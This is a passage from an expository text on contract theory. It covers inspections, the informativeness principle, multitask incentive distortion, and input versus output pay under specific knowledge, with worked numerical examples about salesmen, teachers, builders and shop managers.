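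Random checks also create a problem for the principal. If the threat of a check makes the agent do what she wants, she may be tempted to skip the check and save its cost. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) describes the economist Peter-J. Jost's 1991 solution, in which the best contract requires the principal to either carry out the inspection or pay the agent what it would have cost. She spends the same amount either way, so she has no reason to skip it.

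The principal may also learn how the work is going before it is finished. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who gains 5 if a student's program works. The student can prepare for a mid-term presentation at a cost of 1.8, which gives her a 90% chance of passing. If she passes, the program is certain to work. If she does not prepare, she fails the presentation, but the program still has a 10% chance of working without further effort.

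Zhang and Fang's teacher pays 2 if the student passes the presentation and 0.1 if the program works, which leaves her 2.66 on average. By the same figures, if she paid only for a working program, the best payment would be 2.22 and would leave her 2.53. The presentation is better evidence of effort because an idle student never passes it but sometimes gets a working program.

Zhang and Fang find that basing pay on checkpoints gains the principal nothing when the final result already reveals which checkpoint the agent reached, as the informativeness principle suggests. It also gains nothing when the checkpoint shows how promising the project is but gives no evidence of what the agent did earlier, though the principal can still gain by cancelling an unpromising project. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, published in October 2026, still lists the inspection of actions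 and outcomes among the topics researchers have only partly explored.

### What the principle leaves open

The informativeness principle assumes that information is free, and it does not show how much a measurement is worth. The best contract uses the rating with noise variance 100, but the rating raises the surplus only from 0.1667 to 0.1678, so hiring a supervisor to produce it is worthwhile only if the supervisor costs less than about 0.0011. Holmstrom observes that a measurement can never be worth more than seeing the action itself, and that even this is sometimes worth almost nothing, as in Mirrlees's example of the ruinous fine. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, explain that the gain is hard to estimate because, outside special cases, economists cannot solve for the best contract and so cannot calculate how it changes when the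 information improves.

The principle also doesn't settle a choice between two measurements when neither contains all the information in the other. Suppose the principal can't directly observe whether a project succeeded. She can hire an auditor, who certifies half of the successful projects and never certifies a failed one, or a manager, who calls every project a success or a failure and is right 80% of the time.

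If the agent does not mind risk and his pay cannot fall below zero, the auditor is the better choice. A bonus of 50 for a certificate is enough to make him work and costs the principal 20 on average, the same as if she could see the result. Using the manager's report would cost her about 28. But if the agent values money as the repairman does and is paid well above the floor, the manager's report is cheaper, because the risk premium is about 37% smaller than with the auditor.

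Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, works out when one measurement is at least as cheap as another for every agent and every job. If the true result is simply success or failure, this happens only when someone could produce the worse measurement by adding random errors to the better one. Neither the manager's report nor the auditor's certificate can be produced from the other in this way, so the principal has to know her agent before she can choose. In 1982, Holmström called it an open question whether measurements could be ranked for contracts without such a relation between them. Xia shows that they sometimes can when there are more than two possible results.

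Even when a measurement belongs in the contract, its effect on pay can be hard to predict. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, in *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts*, consider managers who get paid once their results pass a threshold. Weak performance across the industry should lower the threshold, but a signal of good performance need not lower it.

A more serious limit is that Holmstrom's proof uses the first-order approach, which checks only whether the agent would gain by working slightly more or slightly less. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) shows that the principle can fail when he is tempted by a quite different action. For example, an employee might work on a suitable project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project that interests him. His hours in the office are evidence of whether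 he shirked. But if the far-fetched project is what tempts him, he will pursue it from his desk. Paying for his hours then gains the firm nothing, while an audit of which project he worked on would help.

A measurement can help distinguish hard work from every alternative and still be useless in the contract, though only by coincidence. Suppose successful projects carry a red or a blue stamp. An agent who works hard gets a red success with probability 1/4 and a blue one with probability 1/4. The agent can also idle in two ways, neither of which takes any effort. One gives a red success with probability 1/4 and a blue one with probability 1/8, and the other gives the reverse. Paying more for blue successes than for red ones would make the first kind of idling less attractive and the second more attractive by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the colour.

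Chaigneau and colleagues prove that such exact ties are the only exceptions, and any small change in the probabilities would break them. Otherwise, when a flat wage would not be enough, a measurement has value if it helps distinguish the action the principal wants from each of the other actions the agent could take.

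## Theory: work that the measurement misses

In the linear model, the salesman chooses only how hard to work. A real salesman also chooses whether to spend his time finding new customers, looking after old ones or helping a colleague. If his employer pays a commission on new orders, he will probably spend more time on new customers and less on everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom adapted the linear model to jobs like this in their 1991 article. They hoped to explain why employers so often pay a fixed wage, even when they have a good measure of output and workers who would respond to a bonus.

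### Why the best bonus can be zero

One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can see when he finishes, but she has no measure of his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. Delays are common and can badly disrupt her life, yet home renovation contracts, unlike many commercial construction contracts, rarely reward punctuality.

The model assumes that the builder's cost of effort depends only on the total attention he gives the job, so a unit of attention given to care adds as much to that cost as a unit given to speed. It also assumes that he enjoys working up to a point and will do that much without a bonus. Most earlier models assumed that an agent does nothing unless his pay depends on it.

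Suppose that giving the job *T* units of attention costs him (*T* − 4)²/2, so he is happiest at 4 units. The renovation is worth 2√(care × speed) to the homeowner, which is nothing if he neglects either task. On a fixed wage he gives the job 4 units and does not mind how he divides them, so he agrees when she asks for 2 units of each. The renovation is then worth 4 and the work costs him nothing, so the surplus is 4. If she could measure both tasks, she would ask for 2.5 units of each, and the surplus would be 4.5.

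If she now adds even a one-cent bonus for speed, the builder can earn more by moving attention from care to speed, without any extra effort. He therefore moves all of it, and the renovation is worth nothing. A larger bonus makes him work longer, but still only on speed. A penalty for speed would make him stop hurrying altogether, which is just as bad. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder does not mind risk and the homeowner can record his progress exactly.

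An agent who can move his attention freely will work on two tasks only if an extra unit of attention earns him the same on both. The homeowner cannot pay for care, so if she wants any, she cannot pay for speed either. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the buyer can specify and check their quality, and a bonus for speed does less harm. Another possible explanation they mention is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which voids any deadline.

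The fixed wage does well only because the builder will do some work without a bonus. If he disliked every minute of the work, a fixed wage would get the homeowner nothing. The fixed wage also does well only if she needs both tasks done. If a quick, careless renovation were still worth a great deal to her, she might do better to pay for speed and accept the carelessness.

### Tasks that compete only in part

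Tasks rarely compete as completely as the builder's do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a teacher whose school wants to base her pay on test scores. Supporters of such schemes expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they can concentrate on the basic skills that the tests cover.

In the model, the tests measure the teacher's effort on basic skills, plus noise with variance σ². Nobody can measure her effort on thinking skills, but she enjoys teaching them and does some of it unpaid. Let *v*₁ be what an extra unit of effort on basic skills is worth to the school, and *v*₂ the same for thinking skills. Let *k* be the effort on thinking skills that she gives up for each extra unit she puts into basic skills. If the other cost parameters equal 1, the best share to pay her on test scores is

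β = (*v*₁ − *kv*₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(1 − *k*²)).

The numerator is the value of an extra unit of effort on basic skills, minus the value of the teaching it displaces. The denominator allows for risk, as in the one-task model. When *k* is zero, the tasks do not affect each other and the formula becomes the earlier one. The next table sets *v*₁ and *v*₂ to 1.

| Thinking-skills effort lost per unit of basic-skills effort (*k*) | Best share, exact scores | Best share, noisy scores (*r* = 2, σ² = 1) |
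|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

As *k* approaches 1, the teacher becomes like the builder and the share falls to zero. It can reach zero at a lower *k* if the neglected task matters more. With *k* at 0.5 and thinking skills worth twice as much as basic skills, the best share is zero however accurate the tests are. If thinking skills are worth more than that, the formula gives a negative share, which would pay the teacher more for worse scores. She could easily make her pupils score badly, so in practice the school would do best to pay nothing for scores.

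A negative *k* means that work on one task makes the other easier for the teacher, for instance because the same lesson plans serve both. The school should then pay more for scores than if the tasks were unrelated. Skills that merely reinforce each other in the pupils' minds do not have the same effect.

Prendergast (1999) predicted from this theory that employers will not use explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where workers have many opportunities to shift their effort.

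### The angle between the measure and the goal

Prendergast credits the multitask problem to Holmstrom and Milgrom and also to George Baker, who published his own analysis in 1992. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that the agent in Baker's model misdirects his effort between situations rather than between tasks. They note that the mathematics is the same, because working in two situations is like having two tasks. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) later described performance measures by their distortion and their risk.

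Distortion is easiest to see when there is no noise at all. Suppose the salesman puts effort *e*₁ into finding new customers and *e*₂ into looking after old ones, which costs him (*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/2. The value of his work to the firm and his measured performance are

value = **f**·**e** = *f*₁*e*₁ + *f*₂*e*₂

measure = **g**·**e** = *g*₁*e*₁ + *g*₂*e*₂.

The pair **f** = (*f*₁, *f*₂) lists how much each kind of effort adds to the firm's profit, and **g** lists how much each adds to the measure. If the salesman gets a share β of the measure, he chooses *e*₁ = β*g*₁ and *e*₂ = β*g*₂. His effort therefore follows **g**, and β determines only how much of it he makes. Subtracting his costs from the value leaves a surplus of

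β(**f**·**g**) − β²(**g**·**g**)/2,

which is largest when β = **f**·**g**/**g**·**g**.

If we draw **f** and **g** as arrows with an angle θ between them, the best share is cos θ times the length of **f** divided by the length of **g**. The surplus is then cos² θ times the first-best surplus. The length of **g** does not affect the surplus, since an employer who counts sales in cents instead of dollars can make the share a hundred times smaller.

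Suppose **f** = (3, 4), so that looking after old customers is the more valuable work, but the employer pays on new orders and **g** = (5, 0). Then **f**·**g** is 15 and **g**·**g** is 25, so the best share is 0.6. The salesman puts 3 units of effort into new customers and none into old ones. His work is worth 9 and costs him 4.5, so the surplus is 4.5. In the first-best he would make effort (3, 4), which is worth 25 and costs 12.5, leaving 12.5. Other measures, each with an arrow of length 5, would give these results:

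| Measure **g** | Angle from **f** = (3, 4) | Best share | Effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0° | 1.00 | (3, 4) | 12.5 |
| (4, 3) | 16° | 0.96 | (3.84, 2.88) | 11.5 |
| (0, 5) | 37° | 0.80 | (0, 4) | 8.0 |
| (5, 0) | 53° | 0.60 | (3, 0) | 4.5 |
| (4, −3) | 90° | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The measure in the last row goes up when he finds new customers and goes down when he spends time on old ones. Under any commission based on this measure, the firm would lose as much from neglected customers as it gained from new ones.

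Without a commission, the salesman would do no work for old customers, so a commission on new orders does not take him away from them. Some commission is therefore worth paying whenever the angle is below 90°. The builder, by contrast, would have taken care without a bonus, and paying him for speed makes him stop. Before offering a commission, an employer needs to know what her staff already do without one.

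### The problem with results and the problem with checklists

New orders are a result, but they leave out another result, repeat business from satisfied customers. The employer could instead pay for an input, such as the salesman's visits to possible new customers. If each unit of effort adds 5 visits, **g** is again (5, 0) and the surplus is again 4.5. Even if she could see his work on new customers perfectly and write a forcing contract for it, she would ask for 3 units and pay him the 4.5 they cost him, and the surplus would still be 4.5. To get more, she would have to include the care of old customers in the contract, and it's hard to specify in advance how to listen to an unhappy customer.

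A measure can also include work that is worth nothing to the firm. Suppose it counts both useful activities in exactly the right proportion but also counts a third, useless one. With **f** = (3, 4, 0) and **g** = (3, 4, 5), the best share is 0.5 and the salesman makes effort (1.5, 2, 2.5). The surplus falls from 12.5 to 6.25 because the firm gets less useful work and also has to compensate him for the useless work.

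Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, gives the example of AT&T, which paid software engineers by the line of code and got programs longer than necessary. Lines of code are somewhere between an input and a result, but a result can be just as easy to inflate. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who tried to improve her own rating in 1989 by giving her pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test.

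Distortion also costs the principal more when the agent has no money to lose. In Thiele's model, where the principal cannot charge the agent anything, the best bonus is half what the formula above gives. The salesman's share of new orders would be 0.3, and the employer's profit would be 2.25 instead of 4.5.

### Precise measures and faithful ones

The employer could avoid the distortion by paying the salesman on the profit of his whole region, which reflects everything he does. But it also depends on the economy, the weather and his colleagues. If a measure has noise with variance σ², the best share becomes

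β = **f**·**g** / (**g**·**g** + *r*σ²),

and the surplus becomes (**f**·**g**)²/[2(**g**·**g** + *r*σ²)]. If the agent doesn't mind risk, then *r* is zero and the faithful measure is better however noisy it is. If he does, the employer has to weigh its noise against the distortion in the other measure. Baker argues that many difficult questions about real incentive contracts come down to this trade-off.

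The next table compares new orders, for which **g** = (5, 0), and regional profit, for which **g** = (3, 4). The employer measures new orders exactly. The salesman's risk aversion *r* is 2.

| Variance of regional profit | Surplus, pay on orders | Surplus, pay on regional profit | Surplus, pay on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| 22 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

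Once the variance exceeds about 22, paying on orders alone is better than paying on profit alone. Paying on both is better than either, unless profit has no noise, in which case profit alone does as well. With a variance of 9, for example, the employer pays the salesman 0.47 of regional profit and 0.32 of orders. The profit share gives him a reason to look after old customers, and the commission on orders raises his effort on new ones to the first-best level of 3 without adding any risk. Even at a variance of 50, a small share of profit is worth paying, because profit is the only measure that his work for old customers affects.

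### Adding measures

Thiele showed in an earlier paper that the employer can remove the distortion completely with enough suitable measures. For the salesman, two measures are enough if they have no noise and their arrows point in different directions. Suppose a customer survey has **g** = (4, 2). Paying on the survey alone gives a surplus of 10. If the employer pays 2 for each point on the survey and deducts 1 for each point of orders, the salesman gets 3 per unit of effort on new customers and 4 per unit on old ones, and the surplus rises to 12.5.

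The contract deducts pay for orders because the survey already rewards finding new customers too much. A real employer could hardly use it, since the salesman would delay or hide his orders. It also amplifies noise, so if both measures had a variance of 1, his pay would have a variance of 5. And most jobs involve many more activities than the employer has measures.

A new measure also shifts workers' attention from one task to another. Thiele cites a study of the University of Rochester's business school, which changed how it evaluated and rewarded its faculty in the early 1990s. Their teaching improved a great deal, but they produced less research.

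Thiele asks whether the principal should pay for better measures herself or hire a supervisor to produce them. Hiring a supervisor is generally better when the existing measure is badly distorted and the supervisor's evaluations are precise enough. But the principal cannot see how hard the supervisor works at gathering information, so she has a second moral hazard problem to solve.

### Changing the job

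Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can encourage a task either by paying more for it or by making the agent's other activities less attractive. The second way is useful when she cannot measure the task.

An employer can ban some activities, and whether a ban is worthwhile can depend on how she pays. Suppose an employee's time is worth 100 dollars an hour to the firm, and spending *t* hours a day on a private business is worth 120*t* − 20*t*² dollars to him. His employer can ban the business but cannot limit how long he spends on it. On a fixed wage he would spend 3 hours a day on it, which would be worth 180 dollars to him, but the firm would lose 300 dollars' worth of his time, so she should ban it. If he earned 90 dollars for each hour he gave the firm, he would spend only 45 minutes on the business. That would be worth about 79 dollars to him and the firm would lose 75 dollars'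 worth of his time, so she should allow it. A ban is worthwhile only if he earns less than 80 dollars for each hour he gives the firm.

By this argument, a salesman on commission should have more freedom during the day than an office worker on a fixed wage, and the rigid rules of a bureaucracy can be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. An employer may be right to ban one activity and allow another that is worth less for any given amount of time, because the first tempts the agent to spend too long on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also expected people who work from home to rely more on performance pay.

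The principal can also change who owns the equipment. A delivery driver who earns a fee per delivery has a reason to wear out the company's van. If he owns the van, he bears the cost of the wear. But on a fixed wage he would then look after the van and make few deliveries, so the firm has to pay him well for each one. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why independent contractors usually have strong incentives and employees weak ones. They note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. Ownership also exposes the driver to changes in the van's value, so it is better suited to cases where the agent can tolerate risk and the equipment's value is fairly predictable.

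A third possibility is to divide the work differently. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught thinking skills, the school could pay the first on test scores without affecting what the second does. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for two identical workers who can split many small tasks between them. The principal should put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job, with strong incentives and more work, and the tasks that are hard to measure in the other. She should also make only one worker responsible for each task, because if two workers share a task, each needs a stake in its results, and she pays two risk premiums instead of one.

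They warn that their model exaggerates the principal's freedom to split jobs, since a worker who controls speed usually controls quality too. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, reached a different conclusion about sharing. He found that joint accountability can be best when multitask problems are severe or risk matters little, and that having several workers share a badly measured task is sometimes better.

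### Relying on a supervisor's judgement

A supervisor who works with the salesman may know whether he looks after his old customers, even if she couldn't prove it in court. The firm can promise him a bonus that depends on her opinion. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) studies such promises. The firm can break them, so they work only if it would lose more by breaking them than it would save.

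In the salesman's case, the firm could promise a bonus of 12.5 a year for effort (3, 4), which just covers his costs and leaves the firm a profit of 12.5. If it refused to pay, it would save 12.5 once, but he would never trust it again. The firm would then have to pay him on orders and would make only 4.5 a year. At an interest rate of 10%, losing 8 every year is equivalent to losing 80 today, which is more than the 12.5 saved, so the firm keeps its promise.

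Suppose the firm also had a better objective measure, with **g** = (4, 3). It could then make about 11.5 a year even if the salesman didn't trust it. Breaking the promise would cost it only about 1 a year, a present value of about 10, which is less than the 12.5 it would save. The salesman can work this out, so he has no reason to believe the promise. Baker and colleagues proved that when objective measures are close enough to perfect, no promise of this kind can work. In other circumstances, a better objective measure makes the firm more trustworthy, because the relationship becomes more valuable and the firm would lose more by ending it. The firm should then rely more on the supervisor's judgement.

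Some firms use such judgements as a check on formal measures. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2006) found in *Performance Measure Properties* that car dealerships used rewards decided on afterwards, such as promotions, to deter managers from manipulating their bonus measures. But employees can spend time impressing the supervisor, which raises her opinion of them without adding to the firm's profit. This has the same effect as the useless third activity in the salesman's measure.

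## Theory: agents who know more than the principal

A supervisor can judge a salesman's work only if she has some idea of what he should be doing. She may see that he spends every day on the road and still not know whether he is visiting the right customers, because he learns things from them that she doesn't. Economists say an agent has specific knowledge when he knows which actions are best and the principal does not. Specific knowledge weakens input-based pay, because a forcing contract has to name the right action.

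The principal's ignorance does no harm by itself. Suppose an employer can see how hard her salesman works and compensates him exactly for his effort, whichever customers he visits. If he doesn't care which ones he visits, he will go to the most profitable ones when she asks him to, and she gets the first-best outcome without knowing who they are. But if he prefers, say, customers who live near his home, he will visit those, and she cannot tell that others would have bought more.

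### A choice between two tasks

Suppose an agent can do one of two tasks, one worth 10 to the principal and the other worth 4, and only the agent knows which is which. Both take the same effort, which the principal can see. The agent slightly prefers one task for reasons unrelated to its value, so if she pays him for effort and asks his advice, he will recommend the one he likes.

With input pay, the principal therefore has to choose the task herself. If she chooses the valuable one with probability *p*, she gets on average

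10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*.

With result pay, the agent chooses the task worth 10. Suppose paying for results costs the principal 2, partly to measure them and partly to compensate him for the risk, so she gets 8. Input pay is better for her when 4 + 6*p* is more than 8, that is, when she guesses right more than two-thirds of the time.

A principal who has to guess which task is better gets 7 on average from input pay, so she should pay for results. If she can identify the better task nine times in ten, input pay gives her 9.4 on average, and she should assign the task.

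The difference in value between the tasks matters too. If the tasks were worth 8 and 6, guessing would give her 7 on average and result pay would give her 6, so she should not pay for results however little she knows. If they were worth 14 and 0, she would need to be right more than six times in seven for input pay to be better.

### Assigning the work or delegating it

Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, develops this comparison into a theory of when firms delegate. In one example, a construction company has projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions, monitors the project manager and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties his pay to the project's profit. The linear model instead predicts a weaker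 link between pay and profit in Armenia, because profit there is a noisier measure of the manager's work.

To isolate the effect of the agent's knowledge, Prendergast assumes that the agent is risk-neutral. The agent can do only one of several tasks, and he knows what each is worth. The principal knows only the probability of each possible value. The agent also gets a small private benefit from one task, but the principal doesn't know which. She can measure his effort or his output, but measuring output costs more. Prendergast uses the extra cost to represent all the drawbacks of paying for results, including the multitask problem.

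In the simplest case there are two tasks, and their values come independently from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ. (Here σ measures how much the value of a task varies, not the noise in a performance measure.) Since the tasks look the same to the principal, assigning either gives her an average one. An agent paid for results chooses the better of the two, which on average is worth σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more. If the private benefit is negligible, she should pay for results when

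σ/√π > the extra cost of paying for results.

If the extra cost is 2, result pay is better when σ is above about 3.5 (a variance of about 12.6). More uncertainty therefore makes result pay more likely.

The principal usually has some idea which task is better. Suppose that one task is worth 2 more than the other on average, and that each task's value is equally likely to fall anywhere within *x* of its average. If *x* is greater than 1, Prendergast's formula implies that letting the agent choose, instead of assigning him the task that is better on average, raises the expected value by (2*x* − 2)³/(24*x*²). The table again assumes that result pay costs an extra 2.

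| Largest departure from the average (*x*) | Value of letting the agent choose | Better contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Assign the task and pay for effort |
| 5 | 0.85 | Assign the task and pay for effort |
| 10 | 2.43 | Delegate and pay for results |
| 15 | 4.07 | Delegate and pay for results |

In the first row, the task that looks better to the principal always is better, so the agent knows nothing useful that the principal doesn't. In the last row, the task that looks better to the principal is often the wrong one.

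With three or more tasks and moderate uncertainty, the principal may do best to rule out the least promising task, let the agent choose among the others and still pay him for effort. She gains from this when the agent's favourite is the task she has ruled out, because he then has no preference among the rest and can choose the one that is best for her.

Prendergast also predicts more result pay in complex jobs. When all the tasks look alike to the principal, the best of three is worth about 0.85σ more than an average one, so the variance at which result pay becomes worthwhile falls from 12.6 with two tasks to 5.6 with three. Multitask theory predicts less result pay in complex jobs. *Employee Discretion and Performance Pay* (2009) compares the two theories. Both imply that employers will combine discretion with performance pay, but they differ on whether complex jobs will have more or less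 of both.

The same reasoning applies when the agent's private knowledge is about himself rather than the work. Many employers don't know at what hours an employee is tired, so they set a task and a deadline, let him decide when to do it, and check whether he has finished. Paying for results can even be useful when neither side knows what the agent should be doing. In a new firm whose plans change every month, a contract that lists the right actions would need constant renegotiation, while a share of the profits would not.

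### When uncertainty does not favour result pay

Prendergast's argument is weaker when the agent tends to like the work that is most useful to the principal. With two tasks, an agent whose preference is unrelated to the tasks' value will prefer the better one half the time. If he prefers it three-quarters of the time, the variance at which paying for results becomes worthwhile is four times as high. An employer who can hire people with suitable tastes therefore has less need to pay for results.

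The agent may also have useful information to give the principal. In a version with three tasks, he names his own favourite and the one that is best for her, and she picks one of the two at random. This rules out the task that neither of them wants. It raises the variance at which result pay becomes worthwhile from 5.6 to about 22, but it works only if the agent is indifferent among all the tasks except his favourite. If he had a second favourite, he would name that one instead of hers.

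For Prendergast, the critical assumption is that good measures of output are available. A project manager who wants to keep an unprofitable project going can doctor its accounts. If this is equally easy everywhere, it makes result pay less attractive in both Canada and Armenia, but uncertainty still favours result pay. But accounting may be less standardised in Armenia, which would make results easiest to fake where headquarters knows least. Similarly, a surgeon paid according to how many patients survive may avoid risky cases. Colleagues would probably notice if he did this with appendectomies, but are less likely to notice in experimental surgery, where there are few guidelines.

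Prendergast models this by letting the measure respond too much or too little to effort, in a way that only the agent can see, and by making this error larger in more uncertain settings. If the error grows fast enough, greater uncertainty can make result pay less attractive. In the formula, however, a bad measure can at worst destroy the value of the agent's effort, while the value of choosing the right task keeps rising with σ, so result pay becomes the better choice again at high enough levels of uncertainty. The surgeon's case is worse because the bad measure affects which patients he chooses to treat, an effect the formula leaves out.

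Prendergast claims that delegation can outweigh the cost of compensating agents who dislike risk, not that riskier jobs must have more result pay. This would help explain why economists have had little success finding the predicted trade-off between risk and incentives in real pay. Workers in more settled jobs may have equally strong incentives that depend on inputs, which researchers rarely see.

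### Paying for effort and results together

Prendergast mostly compares contracts that use a single measure. Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, lets the principal use both input and output measures in a model where the agent knows more than she does about what his actions will do for her. Input-based pay exposes him to the least risk, but only output-based pay gives him a reason to use what he knows. Raith finds that in general the best contract uses both.

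The two tasks worth 10 and 4 show why. Suppose the cost of 2 for result pay consists of 0.5 for measuring the result and a risk premium of 1.5 for an agent who receives the whole result. Suppose also that he values doing his favourite task as much as an extra 0.6 in pay. If the principal pays him for his effort, she needs to use the result only to make him choose the right task. A tenth of the result is enough, because he then earns 0.6 more from the valuable task than from the other.

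Cutting the share to a tenth cuts the risk premium to a hundredth of its previous value, or 0.015. The principal keeps about 9.5, compared with 8 if she pays only for results and 7 if she pays only for effort and has to guess.

The principal would lose about 2.5 by leaving the result out of this contract, even though she can see the agent's effort exactly. The result is evidence of whether he chose well, which she cannot learn by watching him. This conflicts with a simple reading of the informativeness principle, under which she should leave the result out because it adds no evidence of how hard he worked. The principle can accommodate this contract if the agent's action includes how he responded to what he knew. But when the agent has specific knowledge, even an employer who can observe the work perfectly loses by ignoring the results.

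A variant of the linear model shows how much weight to put on each measure. Suppose that a unit of the agent's effort *e* produces *a* units of output, plus noise with variance σ². The productivity *a* varies from week to week around an average of 1, with variance *V*. The agent knows *a* before he chooses his effort, while the principal sees only his effort and the output. His effort costs him *e*²/2. If she pays him β per unit of output and 1 − β per unit of effort, he chooses

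*e* = 1 + β(*a* − 1).

If β is zero, he works equally hard every week. If β is 1, he works harder in the good weeks by exactly the right amount. Counting only the risk that comes from the noise, the best share of output is

β = *V*/(*V* + *r*σ²).

When *V* is zero, the agent has no useful knowledge and the contract should pay only for effort. When there is no noise, it should pay only for output. With *r* = 2 and σ² = 1, the best share is 0.11 if *V* is 0.25 and 0.33 if *V* is 1.

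In the formula, noise lowers the agent's best share of output, while variation that the agent can see and respond to raises it. The word "risk" usually covers both. If both variances quadruple, the share stays the same. A researcher who knows only that results vary more in one job than in another therefore can't tell which job should tie more pay to results.

The variation matters only if the agent can use it. Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021) studied maternity care in *Different Strokes for Different Folks?* and found that better-qualified providers did better than others when pay depended on output, but not when it depended on inputs.

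### The cost of measuring

The choice also depends on what the firm can easily measure. Lazear and Rosen (1981) argue that input-based pay is generally preferable because it spares workers risk. But when supervisors cannot easily detect shirking, workers paid for their input will shirk, and paying for a more easily measured output can be worth the extra risk. This argument does not assume that workers have special knowledge of which action is best, so a firm could have good reasons to pay for results even if it knew exactly what its staff should do.

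Measurement costs also affect which workers a firm attracts, because people usually know their own ability better than an employer does. Suppose workers produce between 60 and 140 a day, with every amount in that range equally common, and produce the same amount however they are paid. Some firms spend 10 a day per worker measuring output and pay each worker what he produces minus 10. Others measure nothing and pay everyone the same salary. Competition forces the salary up to the average output of the people who accept it.

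The salary cannot be 100, the average output of all workers, because everyone who produces more than 110 would earn more at a firm that measures output. When those workers leave, the average falls, and so does the salary, which makes more workers leave. This stops when the salary reaches 70. Workers who produce less than 80 take the salary, and the other three-quarters choose firms that pay for output.

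In this example, measuring output costs an average of 7.50 per worker and does not increase production. It only moves income from less able workers to more able ones. In a real firm, piece rates might also make people work harder or help managers assign each person suitable work. But workers' willingness to accept pay for results is not evidence that it makes them more productive.

### Who keeps the takings

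In Prendergast's model, the agent signs the contract before he learns what each task is worth. If he already knows more than the principal when he signs, he can use that knowledge to get a better deal. The choice between measuring effort and measuring output then depends partly on who is the residual claimant, the party who keeps what is left after the agreed payments. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Input versus output incentive schemes*, and Khalil and Lawarrée (1995), in *Input versus Output Monitoring*, study this choice.

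Suppose an owner hires a manager for a shop. Effort *e* adds 100*e* to the takings and costs the manager 50*e*², so the best effort is 1. A busy street adds 40 to the takings whatever his effort. Half of all streets are busy, and only the manager knows whether this one is. The owner can measure either the manager's effort or the takings.

If the owner keeps the takings and can see the manager's effort, she pays him 50 for an effort of 1. She gets 50 on a quiet street and 90 on a busy one, or 70 on average. The manager gains nothing from what he knows about the street, because his cost of effort is the same on both.

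If the manager keeps the takings and pays the owner a fee, seeing his effort helps her much less. Managers on both kinds of street make an effort of 1, so she cannot tell them apart by their effort. A manager on a quiet street will pay at most 50. If the owner charges 50, a manager on a busy street also accepts and keeps an information rent of 40. Charging 90 would bring her only 45 on average, because half the managers would refuse.

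If the owner measures the takings instead, the manager on a busy street can still pretend that it is quiet, but only by keeping the takings down. The owner does best by offering two contracts, one that pays 66 for takings of 140 and one that pays 18 for takings of 60. The manager on a quiet street chooses the smaller target, makes an effort of 0.6 and just covers his costs. The manager on a busy street could reach that target with an effort of 0.2 and gain 16, so the larger target has to leave him 16 as well. The owner gets 58 on average. It does not matter who collects the money, since she sees all of it and the contract can divide it in any way.

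| What the owner measures | Who keeps the takings | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Owner | 70 |
| Takings | Either | 58 |
| Effort | Manager | 50 |

Khalil and Lawarrée reach the same ranking. The principal does better by monitoring input if she is the residual claimant and by monitoring output if the agent is. If she can choose both who is the residual claimant and what to monitor, she keeps the residual and monitors input. Maskin and Riley found that output monitoring is better when the agent is the residual claimant. Goodhue and Simon, summarizing this result in *Input Control and Information Asymmetry*, explain that output monitoring leaves able agents with undistorted incentives to work.

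The example favours input monitoring in that an effort of 1 is right on both kinds of street, so the owner loses nothing by not knowing which kind she has. If a busy street also made effort more valuable, she would have to ask the manager how much effort to request. He would have no reason to lie if she paid him exactly enough to compensate for the effort, but even a slight preference for easy days would give him one. She would then need to pay partly on the takings, as in Raith's model.

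*Catching the agent on the wrong foot* (Khalil and Lawarrée, 2001) also studies a principal who decides what to check after the agent has done the work. In the shop, a manager on a busy street who pretends that it is quiet cannot fake both measures. If he makes an effort of 1, takings of 140 reveal the lie. If he makes an effort of 0.6, the takings are 100, as they would be on a quiet street, but a check on his effort reveals the lie. He doesn't know which measure the principal will check, so pretending is risky. The principal can therefore reach the first-best when the agent's advantage in knowledge is small, but not always when it is larger.

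Goodhue and Simon consider a principal who controls only some of the inputs. Food processors, for example, often specify the seed and fertiliser that farmers must use. The processor doesn't know how able each farmer is, so an able farmer can earn a rent by accepting the contract meant for a less able one and producing the small amount it requires at a low cost. If the contract also specifies the other inputs, he can't choose his preferred mix, so he gains less by imitating a less able farmer.

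Goodhue and Simon prove that this control always raises the principal's profit when she understands production as well as the agent does. It may not raise total surplus, because she reduces the rent by asking less able farmers to use an inefficient mix of labour and other inputs. Total surplus falls when labour and the other inputs are poor substitutes for each other. They also point out that a principal who knows less than the agent about production may specify the wrong input.

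### When watching the agent makes him conform

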